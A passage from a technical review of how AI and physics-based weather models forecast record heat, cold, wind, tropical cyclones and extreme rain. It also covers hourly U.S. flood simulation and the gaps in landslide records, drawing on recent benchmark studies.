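variance = *c* + *d* × (ensemble variance)

Wessel and colleagues fitted these numbers for each grid cell and lead time, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction improved the overall CRPS by 14%, about as much as replacing IFS-ENS with GenCast. But ordinary days dominate a fit to all days, and the chance of a record depends on the tail of the fitted distribution. Wessel and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution puts too much probability there.

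AI ensembles have the same problem when corrected in this way. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, scored forecasts of daily maximum temperature one to seven days ahead on a coarser 1.5-degree grid, with ERA5 as the reference and records from 1979 to 2017. They refitted EMOS for each forecast, using the previous 60 days. They also tested their own learned method, STAC, which turns Pangu-Weather's single forecast into 50 members and gives the tail extra weight in training.

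| Forecast | CRPS, all days (°C) | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred | Brier score for records (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | 1.02 | 109 | 28.2 |
| IFS-ENS, corrected | 0.82 | 281 | 30.0 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.96 | 37 | 25.0 |
| WeatherNext 2, corrected | 0.69 | 197 | 23.8 |
| Pangu-Weather with STAC | 0.75 | 107 | 21.2 |

The correction made WeatherNext 2 the best forecast across all days, but the model went from forecasting far too few records to forecasting far too many. The excess grew with the margin above the record. At a threshold one standard deviation of daily temperature above the record, the corrected WeatherNext 2 forecast 6.7 times as many exceedances as occurred, and the corrected IFS-ENS forecast 12.5 times as many.

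STAC scored better on records than the corrected WeatherNext 2 because it gave fewer false alarms. It did worse on days when records fell and better on the other days. Wang and colleagues did just as well with a much simpler fix, which replaced each forecast probability of a record with the rate at which records had recently followed similar forecasts. This brought the corrected WeatherNext 2 down to 97 forecast records per 100 observed and a Brier score of 21.0. The fix works only for the threshold it is fitted to. It also cannot make a model better at telling likely record days from unlikely ones, and WeatherNext 2 was clearly better at this than STAC eight to ten days ahead.

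Even without correction, WeatherNext 2 had an 11% lower Brier score for records than IFS-ENS when scored against ERA5, which agrees with the ranking that Wessel and colleagues found. The two studies disagree on calibration. WeatherNext 2 forecast 103% of the observed number of records in one study and 37% in the other, while IFS-ENS forecast 68% and 109%. The choice of reference data cannot fully explain this, because changing only the reference changes the number of records that occurred, which would move the figures for both ensembles in the same direction. The coarser grid and the use of daily maxima must also matter. A claim that a model is "calibrated for records" therefore applies only to one definition of a record.

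### Records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues asked whether AI ensembles keep their advantage when events exceed the record by larger margins. They compared IFS-ENS with four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast with a coarser grid. They scored forecasts of heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead, on a 1.5-degree grid.

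They measured how far a value is beyond the record in units of local variability:

threshold = record + *k* × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, from 1979 to 2021, of that month's highest value at that place. If the July record is 40 °C and *s* is 1.5 °C, then *k* = 2 means a temperature above 43 °C. For cold, the sign is reversed. None of the AI models trained on data after 2021, so the records of 2022 were new to all of them at that place, month and hour. This tests extrapolation more cleanly than using thresholds that stop in 2017, though the models may have seen similar weather elsewhere.

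The table gives the range of twCRPS skill across the four AI models, with ERA5 as the reference.

| Event and lead time | At the record (*k* = 0) | Two standard deviations beyond (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold, 2 days | 34–41% | 20–42% |

For heat, the advantage over IFS-ENS grew with the margin. For cold, the advantage mostly remained, but it grew with the margin only for WeatherNext 2 and shrank for the other models.

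Results for wind were less consistent. With the threshold set at the record, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16–19% better than IFS-ENS two days ahead, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and at *k* = 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also worse than IFS-ENS, by about 5%, and WeatherNext 2 forecast over five times as many of these extreme winds as occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat IFS-ENS at every margin and lead time. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast did well on wind records two days ahead even though both were almost 20% worse than IFS-ENS over all days at that lead time.

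### Where the gains come from

The growing advantage for heat is weak evidence that AI ensembles are especially good at the most extreme events, because it rests on very few of them. The data contain 5,129 heat records among about 4.8 million combinations of place and time. Only 28 of these exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations, compared with 203 cold records and 200 wind records. Some of the 28 probably came from the same heatwave.

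Because there are so few events, most of the score comes from days without one. Van Velthoven and colleagues split each average score into one part from cases that exceeded the threshold and another from the rest. With the threshold set at the record and a lead time of two days, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat came from cases without a record. For the other three AI models, the share was 54–58%. At *k* = 2, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini all scored worse than IFS-ENS on the 28 cases that exceeded the threshold. On those cases, the ordinary CRPS was 18% worse for WeatherNext 2 and 20% worse for GenCast-mini.

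IFS-ENS forecast 8.3 times as many heat events at this margin as occurred. A system that warns so often will score well when an event occurs, so the scores on those 28 cases don't show that the AI models are worse at forecasting extreme heat. Their large skill over all cases shows that they raise far fewer false alarms, which is useful to a forecaster, but not that they are much better at forecasting such heat.

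Part of the surplus may arise because the thresholds come from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of IFS-ENS. Most of the AI models were trained on ERA5, and Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could explain some of the growth in the AI advantage. But HRES-fc0, which comes from the same forecasting system as IFS-ENS, contains even fewer land cases of heat at this margin (21), so the ensemble would have a surplus against that reference too.

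The cold records are better evidence about extreme events themselves. At *k* = 2 and two days ahead, all four AI models scored better than IFS-ENS on the cases that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average twCRPS on these cases was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for IFS-ENS. For GenCast-mini, 86% of the gain came from these cases. Cold records in 2022 were concentrated in South America and the nearby Pacific, so these results may reflect a handful of weather events.

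The heat results show that a cap at the local record is not a general feature of AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues inferred a "soft cap" of this kind from single forecasts. Such a cap would leave ensembles giving almost no probability to temperatures two standard deviations above the record. But the lowest of the four models, ArchesWeatherGen, gave these temperatures 64% as much probability as their frequency warranted, and U-Cast and GenCast-mini gave more than twice as much as warranted. This comparison does not show whether the models forecast the extremes in the right places.

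### Two reference datasets that disagree

Whether a record occurred depends on the dataset. Using the same ERA5 thresholds for both datasets, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat over land in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 cases were records in both, about half of the ERA5 total and 40% of the HRES-fc0 total. Many of the others were close to each other in place and time. The overlap was larger for less extreme heat.

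HRES-fc0 comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model than ERA5 does and has a finer grid, about 9 km compared with 31 km. They differ most over mountains and along coasts, where the finer grid captures more detail. There are also broad offsets, such as over tropical land, where monthly maxima average about one standard deviation cooler in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5. As a result, the March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0. A "record" in HRES-fc0 is also not a record within one consistent dataset, because the old value comes from a different one.

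Learned models score best against the kind of data they were trained on, so the choice of reference dataset can reverse the ranking. The operational versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2, which were further trained on HRES-fc0, clearly beat IFS-ENS when Wessel and colleagues scored them against that dataset. Against ERA5, they still did better on record heat at 84 hours, when it is daytime over most land, but IFS-ENS had the better Brier score at 72 hours, when it is mostly night. Most of the AI models' loss against ERA5 came from records that appear only in HRES-fc0. The models gave those records a high probability, which counts as a hit against HRES-fc0 and a false alarm against ERA5. An older GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020, doing worst of all the models against HRES-fc0 but clearly beating IFS-ENS against ERA5.

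Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same dependence. When they scored two-day forecasts against HRES-fc0 over all temperatures, WeatherNext 2 was 31% better than IFS-ENS, while the three models trained only on ERA5 were 43% to 61% worse. Those three were also generally worse than IFS-ENS on heat at the record, but mostly better on heat further beyond it.

They re-ran the single-forecast benchmark for 2020 using records from 1979 to 2019, changing one thing at a time. They selected the events from one dataset and measured the errors against either the same dataset or the other one. The table shows the root mean square error two days ahead on the records in ERA5. The AI columns give the range for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

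| Records | HRES, against ERA5 | AI, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES-fc0 | AI, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 | 0.87 | 1.40–1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 | 1.25 | 1.69–1.70 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 | 1.16 | 1.43–1.53 |

Every column uses the same forecasts and events, but the best-scoring model on heat and cold depends on the reference. The ranking also reversed over all days, so the reversal is not specific to extremes. When the reference changed, HRES kept its lead only on wind records, so the original benchmark's result for wind is more robust than its result for temperature.

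Wessel and colleagues tried to correct for the disagreement between the two datasets by treating it as random error. They estimated how often one dataset shows a record when the other doesn't, for each month and level of forecast probability, and adjusted the Brier score accordingly. With this adjustment, the AI ensembles beat IFS-ENS on extreme heat whichever dataset was taken as the truth. However, the adjusted score is no longer proper, and it becomes unreliable at thresholds where the datasets disagree most.

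As a more direct check, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements at 5,778 weather stations, defining each station's records from its own 1979–2017 history. The table shows the Brier skill relative to IFS-ENS for record-breaking events.

| Lead time | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 7% | 10% |
| 84 hours | 16% | 19% |

The AI ensembles also missed fewer of the station records. Between 50% and 52% of the records were above every AI member, compared with 62–63% for IFS-ENS. The AI advantage is therefore real, but it is smaller than against HRES-fc0, where the three-day skills were 21% and 24%. Part of the drop is expected, because a station measures one point and a forecast describes an area many kilometres wide. The station comparison is not fully independent, since both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 use station data. But neither AI model trained on the stations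 directly, and the ranking was the same as with HRES-fc0.

### Rain, gusts and other years

Neither ensemble study covers rain, the main cause of floods. ERA5 is a poor reference for rain because its underlying model produces too much drizzle and too little heavy rain. Biegert and colleagues included daily rainfall records when they corrected single forecasts for 2020, and GraphCast was more informative than HRES at every lead time, but they also used ERA5 as the reference.

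In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) retrained ECMWF's AI ensemble on satellite measurements of rain to make a model called Laxmi. They used a high percentile and fixed amounts as thresholds, not records. One day ahead, Laxmi's skill at forecasting the wettest 5% of cases was over 50% better than that of either the original AI ensemble or IFS-ENS. Yet in the forecasts they checked, Laxmi produced days with more than 100 mm only 38% as often as the satellites recorded them, compared with 17% for IFS-ENS. Above 300 mm, Laxmi produced none, while IFS-ENS produced about 10% of the observed number, so IFS-ENS did better in the range that matters most to flood forecasters. Satellite estimates have errors, and the cause of the missing downpours is unknown, but Laxmi's results look more like an upper limit on the rainfall it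 can forecast than anything in the temperature results does.

The wind results use the wind speed at midnight and noon UTC, averaged over cells more than 100 km across. Gusts, which do much of the damage in storms, last for seconds and usually affect much smaller areas. The scores also treat each place and time separately, so they do not measure whether a single ensemble member contains a realistic heatwave that covers a region for a week.

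The main evidence comes from a single year, 2022, when the tropical Pacific was in its third La Niña in a row. La Niña cools the central and eastern equatorial Pacific, and few heat records were set near the equator that year. An El Niño year would put records in different places. Wang and colleagues also tested 2020, but their archive had no WeatherNext 2 forecasts for that year. ECMWF has given IFS-ENS a finer grid since 2022, so the current version may miss fewer records.

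## Cyclones, downpours and floods in real forecasts

Scores over many thousands of records measure how often a model misses but rarely show why, so researchers also compare forecasts of single events with what happened. In December 2022, for example, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours, a record. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that AI models forecast the front's timing and position three to four days ahead better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce the front's sharpness, and high-resolution physics-based simulations came closer. The meteorologists who studied the front suspect that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, the same reliance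 on past fronts may explain why the AI models missed what was unusual about this one.

An event study can therefore show which process a model got wrong, where, and by how many hours, but not how often the model fails. Researchers usually pick an event because it was extreme, so the forecaster's dilemma applies here too. The result can also depend on which models and lead times are compared. For the February 2021 Texas freeze, one team found that the AI model Aurora matched GFS, the US global physics-based model, one day ahead but did increasingly worse out to day seven. Another team found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times.

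### Cyclones in the right place but too weak

Studying many events of one kind gives more reliable results than a single case and more detail than a global score. The benchmark in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, by Chalumeau and colleagues, covers 178 hurricane-strength tropical cyclones (sustained winds of at least 64 knots, or 33 metres per second). For the 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, it compares IFS-ENS with GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, two AI ensembles trained only on ERA5. For the 53 storms from 2025, it uses the operational GenCast and WeatherNext 2, which were further trained on HRES-fc0. Each forecast had 49 or 50 members, started about 12 hours before the storm's first wind report and ran for 15 days.

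Forecasters often judge an ensemble by the error of its average track, which can mislead. In forecasts of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the IFS-ENS members split into separate clusters a few days into the forecast. The average of several clusters can fall between them, where hardly any member puts the storm. Chalumeau and colleagues instead turned each ensemble into a map of probability density, by placing a smooth bump at every member's storm position and averaging the bumps. The score for a storm is then

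location score = −(average over lead times of ln *p*)

where *p* is the density at the storm's actual position. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 1 means that the better ensemble typically put about 2.7 times as much density in the right place.

| Storms | Ensemble | Location score | Storms on which it beat IFS-ENS | Members that contained the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 13.31 | 68% | 74.9% |
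| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 13.39 | 58% | 73.5% |
| 2021–2023 | IFS-ENS | 13.49 | – | 72.4% |
| 2025 | WeatherNext 2 | 12.13 | About 90% | 78.9% |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational | 12.55 | 78% | 78.0% |
| 2025 | IFS-ENS | 13.06 | – | 66.2% |

In 2025, WeatherNext 2 typically put about 2.5 times as much probability density as IFS-ENS at the storm's true position. GenCast's advantage in the earlier period was only about 20%. The difference between these results is an imperfect measure of progress, because the storms, the AI models and IFS-ENS all changed between the two periods. However, the AI ensembles were ahead of a finer version of IFS-ENS in 2025, since ECMWF had halved its grid spacing to 9 km in June 2023.

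The location score included a storm only if at least ten members of every ensemble contained it at five or more lead times, which left 106 storms in the first period and 41 in the second. The score also ignores any member without the storm. Chalumeau and colleagues chose only cyclones that formed, so their results do not show how often each ensemble forecasts a cyclone that never appears. In TCBench, another benchmark they cite, the US physics-based ensemble GEFS forecast tracks better than the AI ensembles, though TCBench used different models, seasons and scoring rules.

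The 2025 advantage held for stronger storms. IFS-ENS had the worst average location score in every hurricane category, although some groups were small. One warning sign from the earlier period is that FourCastNet 3's location score got steadily worse from weaker to stronger categories, while IFS-ENS did worst on Category 2 storms and better on stronger ones.

To measure storm intensity, Chalumeau and colleagues took each ensemble member's strongest wind in a box around the storm's observed track and compared the average across members with HRES-fc0. WeatherNext 2 was clearly better than GenCast at placing storms, but both models' winds were too weak by similar amounts in the short and middle part of the forecast. IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0.

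ERA5 is probably part of the cause, because its cyclones are weaker than real ones and a model trained on it will learn to produce storms that are too weak. Compared with HRES-fc0, ERA5 underestimated peak winds even more than either AI model did. Further training on HRES-fc0 did not remove the problem, since the winds and pressures in the AI storms remained closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 is the cause. Smoothing is a less likely explanation for WeatherNext 2, whose global wind and pressure fields contain more small-scale variation than those of HRES-fc0. If the training data are the problem, better data should help. This is consistent with the better intensity forecasts of WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a cyclone database.

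To check whether the models' weak storms still have a realistic structure, the benchmark tested whether their winds are stronger when central pressure is lower, as in real cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues took the lowest pressure and the strongest wind from each ensemble member at each time and converted both to ranks, which removes the effect of any overall weakness. The rank correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in HRES-fc0. The WeatherNext 2 result is notable because its loss scores each variable at each place separately, with no term linking wind to pressure. Since its storms have this relationship, a statistical correction of their intensity is more promising than it would be if their structure were wrong as well.

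The same pattern appeared in Hurricane Helene in 2024. Messori and colleagues report that three AI models predicted the hurricane's track as well as GFS did but, unlike GFS, underestimated its strength, as measured by low-level winds and central pressure. A coastal authority could have relied on the AI models to decide where to evacuate, but not to judge how strong the storm would be.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

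Extreme rain is a harder test than cyclone tracks because it depends on small-scale processes that global models represent poorly. The best-studied case is the storm that flooded the United Arab Emirates on 16 April 2024. *UAE's record-breaking rainfall in April 2024* (Abdulla, 2026) gives totals of 142 mm for Dubai and 254 mm for Al Ain. ERA5 has lower values because it averages over large areas. In a 100 by 100 km box around Dubai, ERA5 rainfall peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, almost twice the 1979–2021 record of 33 mm for the same box.

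Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined how three AI models forecast this storm in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025; final version published in 2026 as *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*). They checked the forecasts against ERA5, the data on which the models had trained. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model, both forecast a peak above 50 mm in the right place, with a timing error of no more than about 12 hours. GraphCast's total for the whole event was about 10% too low, and AIFS's was about 15% too low. Eight days ahead, GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm near Dubai, and AIFS did about as well. FuXi forecast the storm at the right time and place, but five days ahead its peak was only about 25 mm, below the old record. One day ahead, it forecast 44 mm.

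These forecasts show that AI models can exceed a local record by a wide margin, but they do not show that the models were better than physics-based ones. Sun and colleagues did not score a physics-based forecast, and they note that ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately. ECMWF later ran an early ensemble version of AIFS on the same event. In forecasts started on or after 12 April, its average rainfall over Dubai was similar to the physics-based ensemble's, despite a coarse grid of 111 km cells. Its earlier forecasts had less rain.

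The storm also combined strong northward wind with high humidity about 1.5 km above Dubai on 15 and 16 April. Each had been as high before, but never both at once, so the flow of moisture into the region was unprecedented. Checking each variable separately would have missed this. In the terms of this report's first section, the weather was inside the box of past values but outside the hull.

### A test of translocation

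Sun and colleagues consider two ways GraphCast could have forecast 50 mm for a place where it had never seen more than 33 mm. It could have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or it could have learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere (translocation). A global model uses the same weights everywhere, so what it learns from a storm over the Mediterranean can also affect its forecast for the Gulf.

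Translocation requires suitable storms in the training data. The Dubai rain came from an extratropical cyclone, so the team searched the data for such cyclones between 20 and 50 degrees north from November to April, excluding any within 500 km of a tropical cyclone. Many had brought at least as much rain as the Dubai storm, up to 126 mm in 12 hours, and many had carried as much moisture. The Dubai storm was therefore beyond the local record but well within the range of similar storms elsewhere.

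To test whether GraphCast depended on those other storms, Sun and colleagues capped the rain in every similar storm outside the Dubai area in its training data at 30 mm in 12 hours, close to the old Dubai record. They left the data for Dubai unchanged and continued training the model on the altered record for 2008 to 2017. The five-day forecast for Dubai dropped from over 50 mm to just above 30 mm, though it should have changed little if the model extrapolated from local storms.

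The team also checked that they had not damaged the model more broadly. The altered GraphCast still forecast the storm's winds and pressure pattern correctly. Its average accuracy over 72 forecasts from 2024 was almost the same as before, and its rainfall forecasts for the tropics, where they had not capped anything, changed little.

The experiment is good evidence that rainfall in distant storms affects forecasts for Dubai, but weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. The strong storms stayed in the altered data with false rainfall values, so the model had examples of intense moisture flow followed by only 30 mm of rain. Even a model able to extrapolate from weaker storms would learn from these examples to predict no more than 30 mm. Removing the storms would be a cleaner test. Sun and colleagues did this when they withheld strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, but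 retraining GraphCast from scratch would have required too much computing.

Sun and colleagues also calculated how much GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast for Dubai would change if the weather elsewhere changed slightly. The forecast responded to conditions around the whole globe, and AIFS's forecast responded to conditions across a wide band of latitudes. This weakly supports their view that the models use distant information, because a forecast can be sensitive to today's weather over the Atlantic without the model having learned from past Atlantic storms. Sun and colleagues accept that this sensitivity does not guarantee translocation.

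### When no comparable storm exists

Translocation can help in a dry region when wetter regions have similar storms, but it can't help with a storm that is stronger than any of its type anywhere. It helps least in regions that already have the world's heaviest rain for a given type of storm, and in regions whose extremes come from unusual local processes.

GraphCast predicted too little heavy rain even within the range of its training data. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest extratropical cyclones of 2020 to 2023. Each brought at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, well below the training maximum of 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Part of this shortfall could come from choosing storms because they turned out to be so wet. But the team also counted all 12-hour rain amounts in forecasts for April 2024, without selecting events, and found that both GraphCast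 and FuXi produced too few large ones.

Smoothing is a likely reason. GraphCast and FuXi both lose small-scale detail in their rain fields, and FuXi loses much more as the forecast gets longer. FuXi trains partly on forecasts many days ahead, when squared error rewards blurring most. Its Dubai forecast rose from 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, which fits this explanation. The local record was the same at both lead times, so the low five-day forecast cannot have been caused by an inability to exceed it.

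Adding simulated storms may help a model that fails because strong events are too rare in its training data, but a model that fails because its loss rewards blurring needs a different loss or an ensemble design such as GenCast's. The Florida storm probably involved both problems, and Sun and colleagues could not fully separate them.

### Four rainstorms in Hong Kong

A run of storms in Hong Kong shows how much the outcome depends on the type of event. Between 29 July and 5 August 2025, the Hong Kong Observatory issued four black rainstorm warnings, its highest level, for rain above 70 mm in an hour. No previous year had more than three. The 368.9 mm that fell at the Observatory's headquarters on 5 August was the highest August daily total since records began in 1884.

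Chan and Kwok (2025), in *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong*, reviewed forecasts from 27 July by a version of Pangu-Weather that starts from ECMWF's analysis. The public Pangu-Weather does not output rain, so this version presumably has an added step to produce it.

| Date of rainstorm | Days ahead | Rain that the Pangu version forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | 2 | Under 10 mm over Hong Kong, with heavy rain to the south and southeast |
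| 2 August | 6 | Under 10 mm over Hong Kong, with the rainband over the sea to the southeast |
| 4 August | 8 | Up to 200–300 mm in a day near Hong Kong |
| 5 August | 9 | Up to 200–300 mm in a day near Hong Kong |

The longest-range forecasts were the best. A strong southwest monsoon and a broad low-pressure area higher up produced the storms of 4 and 5 August, and global models can forecast such large weather patterns a week ahead. ECMWF's physics-based IFS also forecast the rainband along the coast on those days, but its daily maximum near Hong Kong stayed below 100 mm and was mostly 50 to 70 mm. Later runs of the Pangu version repeated the high amounts, which made the Observatory confident enough to warn the public of particularly heavy rain on the evening of 4 August.

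The first two storms came from small features near the coast, such as a line of converging winds in the Pearl River Estuary. Neither global physics-based models nor AI models forecast these storms well, and Chan and Kwok consider them barely predictable even one day ahead. The large-scale forecast for 29 July was good, but a small error in the position of the storm's upper-level outflow put the predicted heavy rain over the sea.

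They searched past weather for patterns similar to each day's and found no earlier rainstorm for the first two days and at most a couple for the last two, all one warning level lower. That would fit a model that relies on precedents, but the search covered only rainstorms in Hong Kong, and the first two storms would have been hard to forecast anyway. The Pangu version's success on two days also does not show how often it forecasts 200 mm when little rain falls, because a model that usually forecasts far too much rain would have got these days right too.

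In other storms, HRES did better on rainfall amounts. In July 2021, rain in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national hourly record. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison in which GraphCast, started a few days before the event, forecast the rain's location and timing better than HRES. But even when started as the rain began, GraphCast forecast too little total rain and did worse than HRES on the amount.

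### Hourly floods across the United States

Besides a rain forecast, a flood forecast needs a hydrological model to calculate how much water runs off and when it reaches each town. Most of the river models discussed so far work in daily steps, which are too coarse for flash floods. For example, a flow of 10 mm per hour that lasts two hours averages less than 1 mm per hour over the day.

Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, built an hourly hybrid model for more than 800,000 stretches of river in the contiguous United States. They were motivated by floods like the one in July 2025 on a branch of the Guadalupe River in Texas that had no gauge, where intense overnight rain over small, steep catchments turned a low river into a destructive flood within hours.

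Their model works in three stages. First, neural networks use the climate, terrain, soil and weather of each small area, typically about 7 square kilometres, to set the parameters of that area's own copy of the conceptual model HBV. HBV then runs in daily steps for 351 days, so that snow, soil and groundwater stores reach realistic levels, and continues in hourly steps for two weeks. Finally, a routing stage moves the water down the river network, with flood waves travelling faster when the flow is higher. Training adjusts the neural networks for all three stages together to match the flow at the gauges.

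The hybrid also adds a fast path for rain that runs over the ground because it falls faster than the soil can absorb it, which Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had found missing in HBV. Removing both this path and a related change that lets saturated ground release water faster barely changed the median NSE (0.706 instead of 0.710), but it increased the errors in flood peaks in every return-period class, most of all in small, dry catchments with sharp floods.

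Yang and colleagues trained the model on data from 1991 to 2003 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2018. They compared it with the physics-based National Water Model and with LSTM-TRoute, a learned system they use as an operational baseline. On 492 well-studied catchments, they also compared it with MTS-LSTM, a research model that combines a long daily history with recent hourly weather. The table gives median scores on those catchments.

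| Model | Hourly NSE | Error in the highest 2% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.710 | 13.4% |
| MTS-LSTM | 0.726 | 16.8% |
| National Water Model | 0.545 | 17.1% |
| LSTM-TRoute | 0.457 | 37.9% |

Across all 2,831 gauges, the hybrid's median NSE was 0.683, compared with 0.461 for the National Water Model and 0.359 for LSTM-TRoute. Yang and colleagues counted a flood as captured if the simulated peak was within 20% of the observed peak's size and within three hours of its timing. The hybrid captured 33% more floods with return periods of at least 50 years than the National Water Model, and 159% more than LSTM-TRoute. For floods beyond the 100-year level on the smaller set of catchments, the hybrid's typical peak error was roughly 39%, compared with 59% for MTS-LSTM, and its timing error was 3 hours, compared with 5.5.

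This looks like a stronger case for hybrids than the earlier daily experiments, in which hybrids and LSTMs did about equally well on the rarest floods. But part of the gap may come from the rainfall data rather than the hybrid's physics. The hybrid used an hourly rainfall dataset with 1 km cells, while MTS-LSTM used a different one. Rainfall data matter a great deal for flash floods, so a fair test would give both models the same data. Yang and colleagues also compared single models, although averaging several LSTMs usually improves their predictions. They did not withhold large floods from training, so some of the 100-year floods in the test may have been within the range of the training data.

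The counts of captured floods also leave out false alarms, because Yang and colleagues started from floods that happened and looked for a simulated peak within a day of each. The National Water Model is at a disadvantage because it doesn't learn from gauges across the whole country at once, but it has the advantage of representing reservoirs, which the hybrid leaves out.

All of these scores come from running the model on rain that had already fallen, and its errors would grow if it had to use forecast rain. Google's operational system, for example, takes part of its rain from GraphCast, whose five-day forecasts fell far short in the wettest extratropical storms. The test years also end before the 2025 Texas flood. Yang and colleagues' model can estimate flow for every stretch of river, but they have tested it only where gauges exist, and they list its accuracy elsewhere as an open question.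 The model is also much less accurate in dry regions, with a median NSE of 0.343 in the most arid catchments.

Combining learned and physics-based models could improve rain forecasts. After the July 2023 floods in North China, researchers ran WRF, a regional physics-based weather model, with Pangu-Weather supplying the conditions at the region's edges. Messori and colleagues report that this gave useful forecasts of areas with more than 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when GFS supplied those conditions. Pangu-Weather is good at predicting large-scale patterns, and WRF can simulate the intense local rain they produce.

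### What 73 comparisons agree on

Messori and colleagues searched the Web of Science database on 30 October 2026 and found 73 peer-reviewed papers that compare learned and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather, or test a combination of the two. The table summarises the comparisons for events within the range of the training data.

| Type of event | AI models usually better | Physics-based models usually better |
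|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold | Tropics, summer heat, short to medium range | High latitudes, many land areas at longer range |
| Strong wind | Average errors in some regions | Peak winds in storms |
| Heavy rain | Position of the heaviest rain, high-resolution models | Single forecasts of the most extreme amounts |
| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) | Position, average errors | Detection, size and strength |
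| Tropical cyclones | Track | Intensity |

In most of these rows, AI models do well at predicting where and when an event will happen, but physics-based models better predict its strength. The papers on combined models agree with each other most. Learned corrections improved physics-based forecasts of rain, wind gusts, snowfall and cyclone intensity.

Messori and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to differences in method. One study of cyclone intensity reached opposite conclusions depending on whether it used ERA5 or cyclone observations as the truth, which would make sense if ERA5's cyclones are too weak. For atmospheric rivers, AI models often have smaller average errors but produce rivers that are too small and weak for the usual detection programs to find. Many of those programs were designed for physics-based models, which may bias the comparison.

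Which model is better can also depend on who uses the forecast. One study in the review estimated the economic value of AIFS and HRES forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES caught more of the extremes, so it was worth more to users whose protection is cheap relative to the loss. AIFS raised fewer false alarms, so it was worth more to users whose protection is expensive.

Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than learned models, but only a handful of the 73 papers address such events. The main one is the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which has problems with selection and reference data. Most of the rest are case studies with mixed results. In the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES locally and less accurate over the whole region and period, but they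 forecast the sudden cooling afterwards better. In the June 2023 heatwave in northern China, an AI ensemble gave better probability forecasts than ECMWF's, although the average forecasts of both were too cool in the northeast.

Almost all the tests on records used models that give a single forecast and were trained on squared error. The review left out preprints, and it does not cover the October 2026 studies in which AI ensembles mostly beat IFS-ENS on heat records, or the benchmark of 178 cyclones. Messori and colleagues say they know of contrasting results on unprecedented events in unpublished work and are waiting to see which pass peer review. They also note that the published studies of AI ensembles often come from the models' own developers. Excluding preprints helps keep out weak studies, but it also means the conclusion about records applies mainly to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and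 FuXi, which came out in 2022 and 2023.

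## Landslide models tested on events and regions they were not trained on

Learned landslide models are harder to test than river or weather models because the data are poorer. A river gauge records the flow on ordinary days as well as during floods, but no instrument records how close each slope in a region is to failing. Researchers mostly have records only of slopes that failed, and these records often leave out many failures.

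### What a landslide record leaves out

In August 2023, Storm Hans hit southern Norway. Areas usually in a rain shadow received 70 to 100 mm of rain in a day, an amount with a return period of about 100 years. Norway's crowd-sourced landslide database contains 263 shallow landslides from the storm, but researchers found 648 by comparing satellite images from before and after it. About 62% of the landslides in the database were within 50 m of a road, compared with 26% of those found in the satellite images. A model trained on the database would therefore partly learn where people notice landslides.

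A model also needs examples of slopes that did not fail, and nobody maps those. Researchers pick points outside the mapped landslides and assume they are stable, although some may be unmapped slides and others may have been close to failing. The choice of points also determines how hard the test is. If many of them are on flat land, a model can score well just by learning that landslides need a slope. Rüther, Haualand and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial machine learning modelling reveals that soil indicators and tree type best …*, made the test harder by matching 571 landslides from Hans with 571 stable points of similar elevation, steepness and relative rainfall, so the model had to find other differences. Scores are hard to compare between studies that choose their stable points differently.

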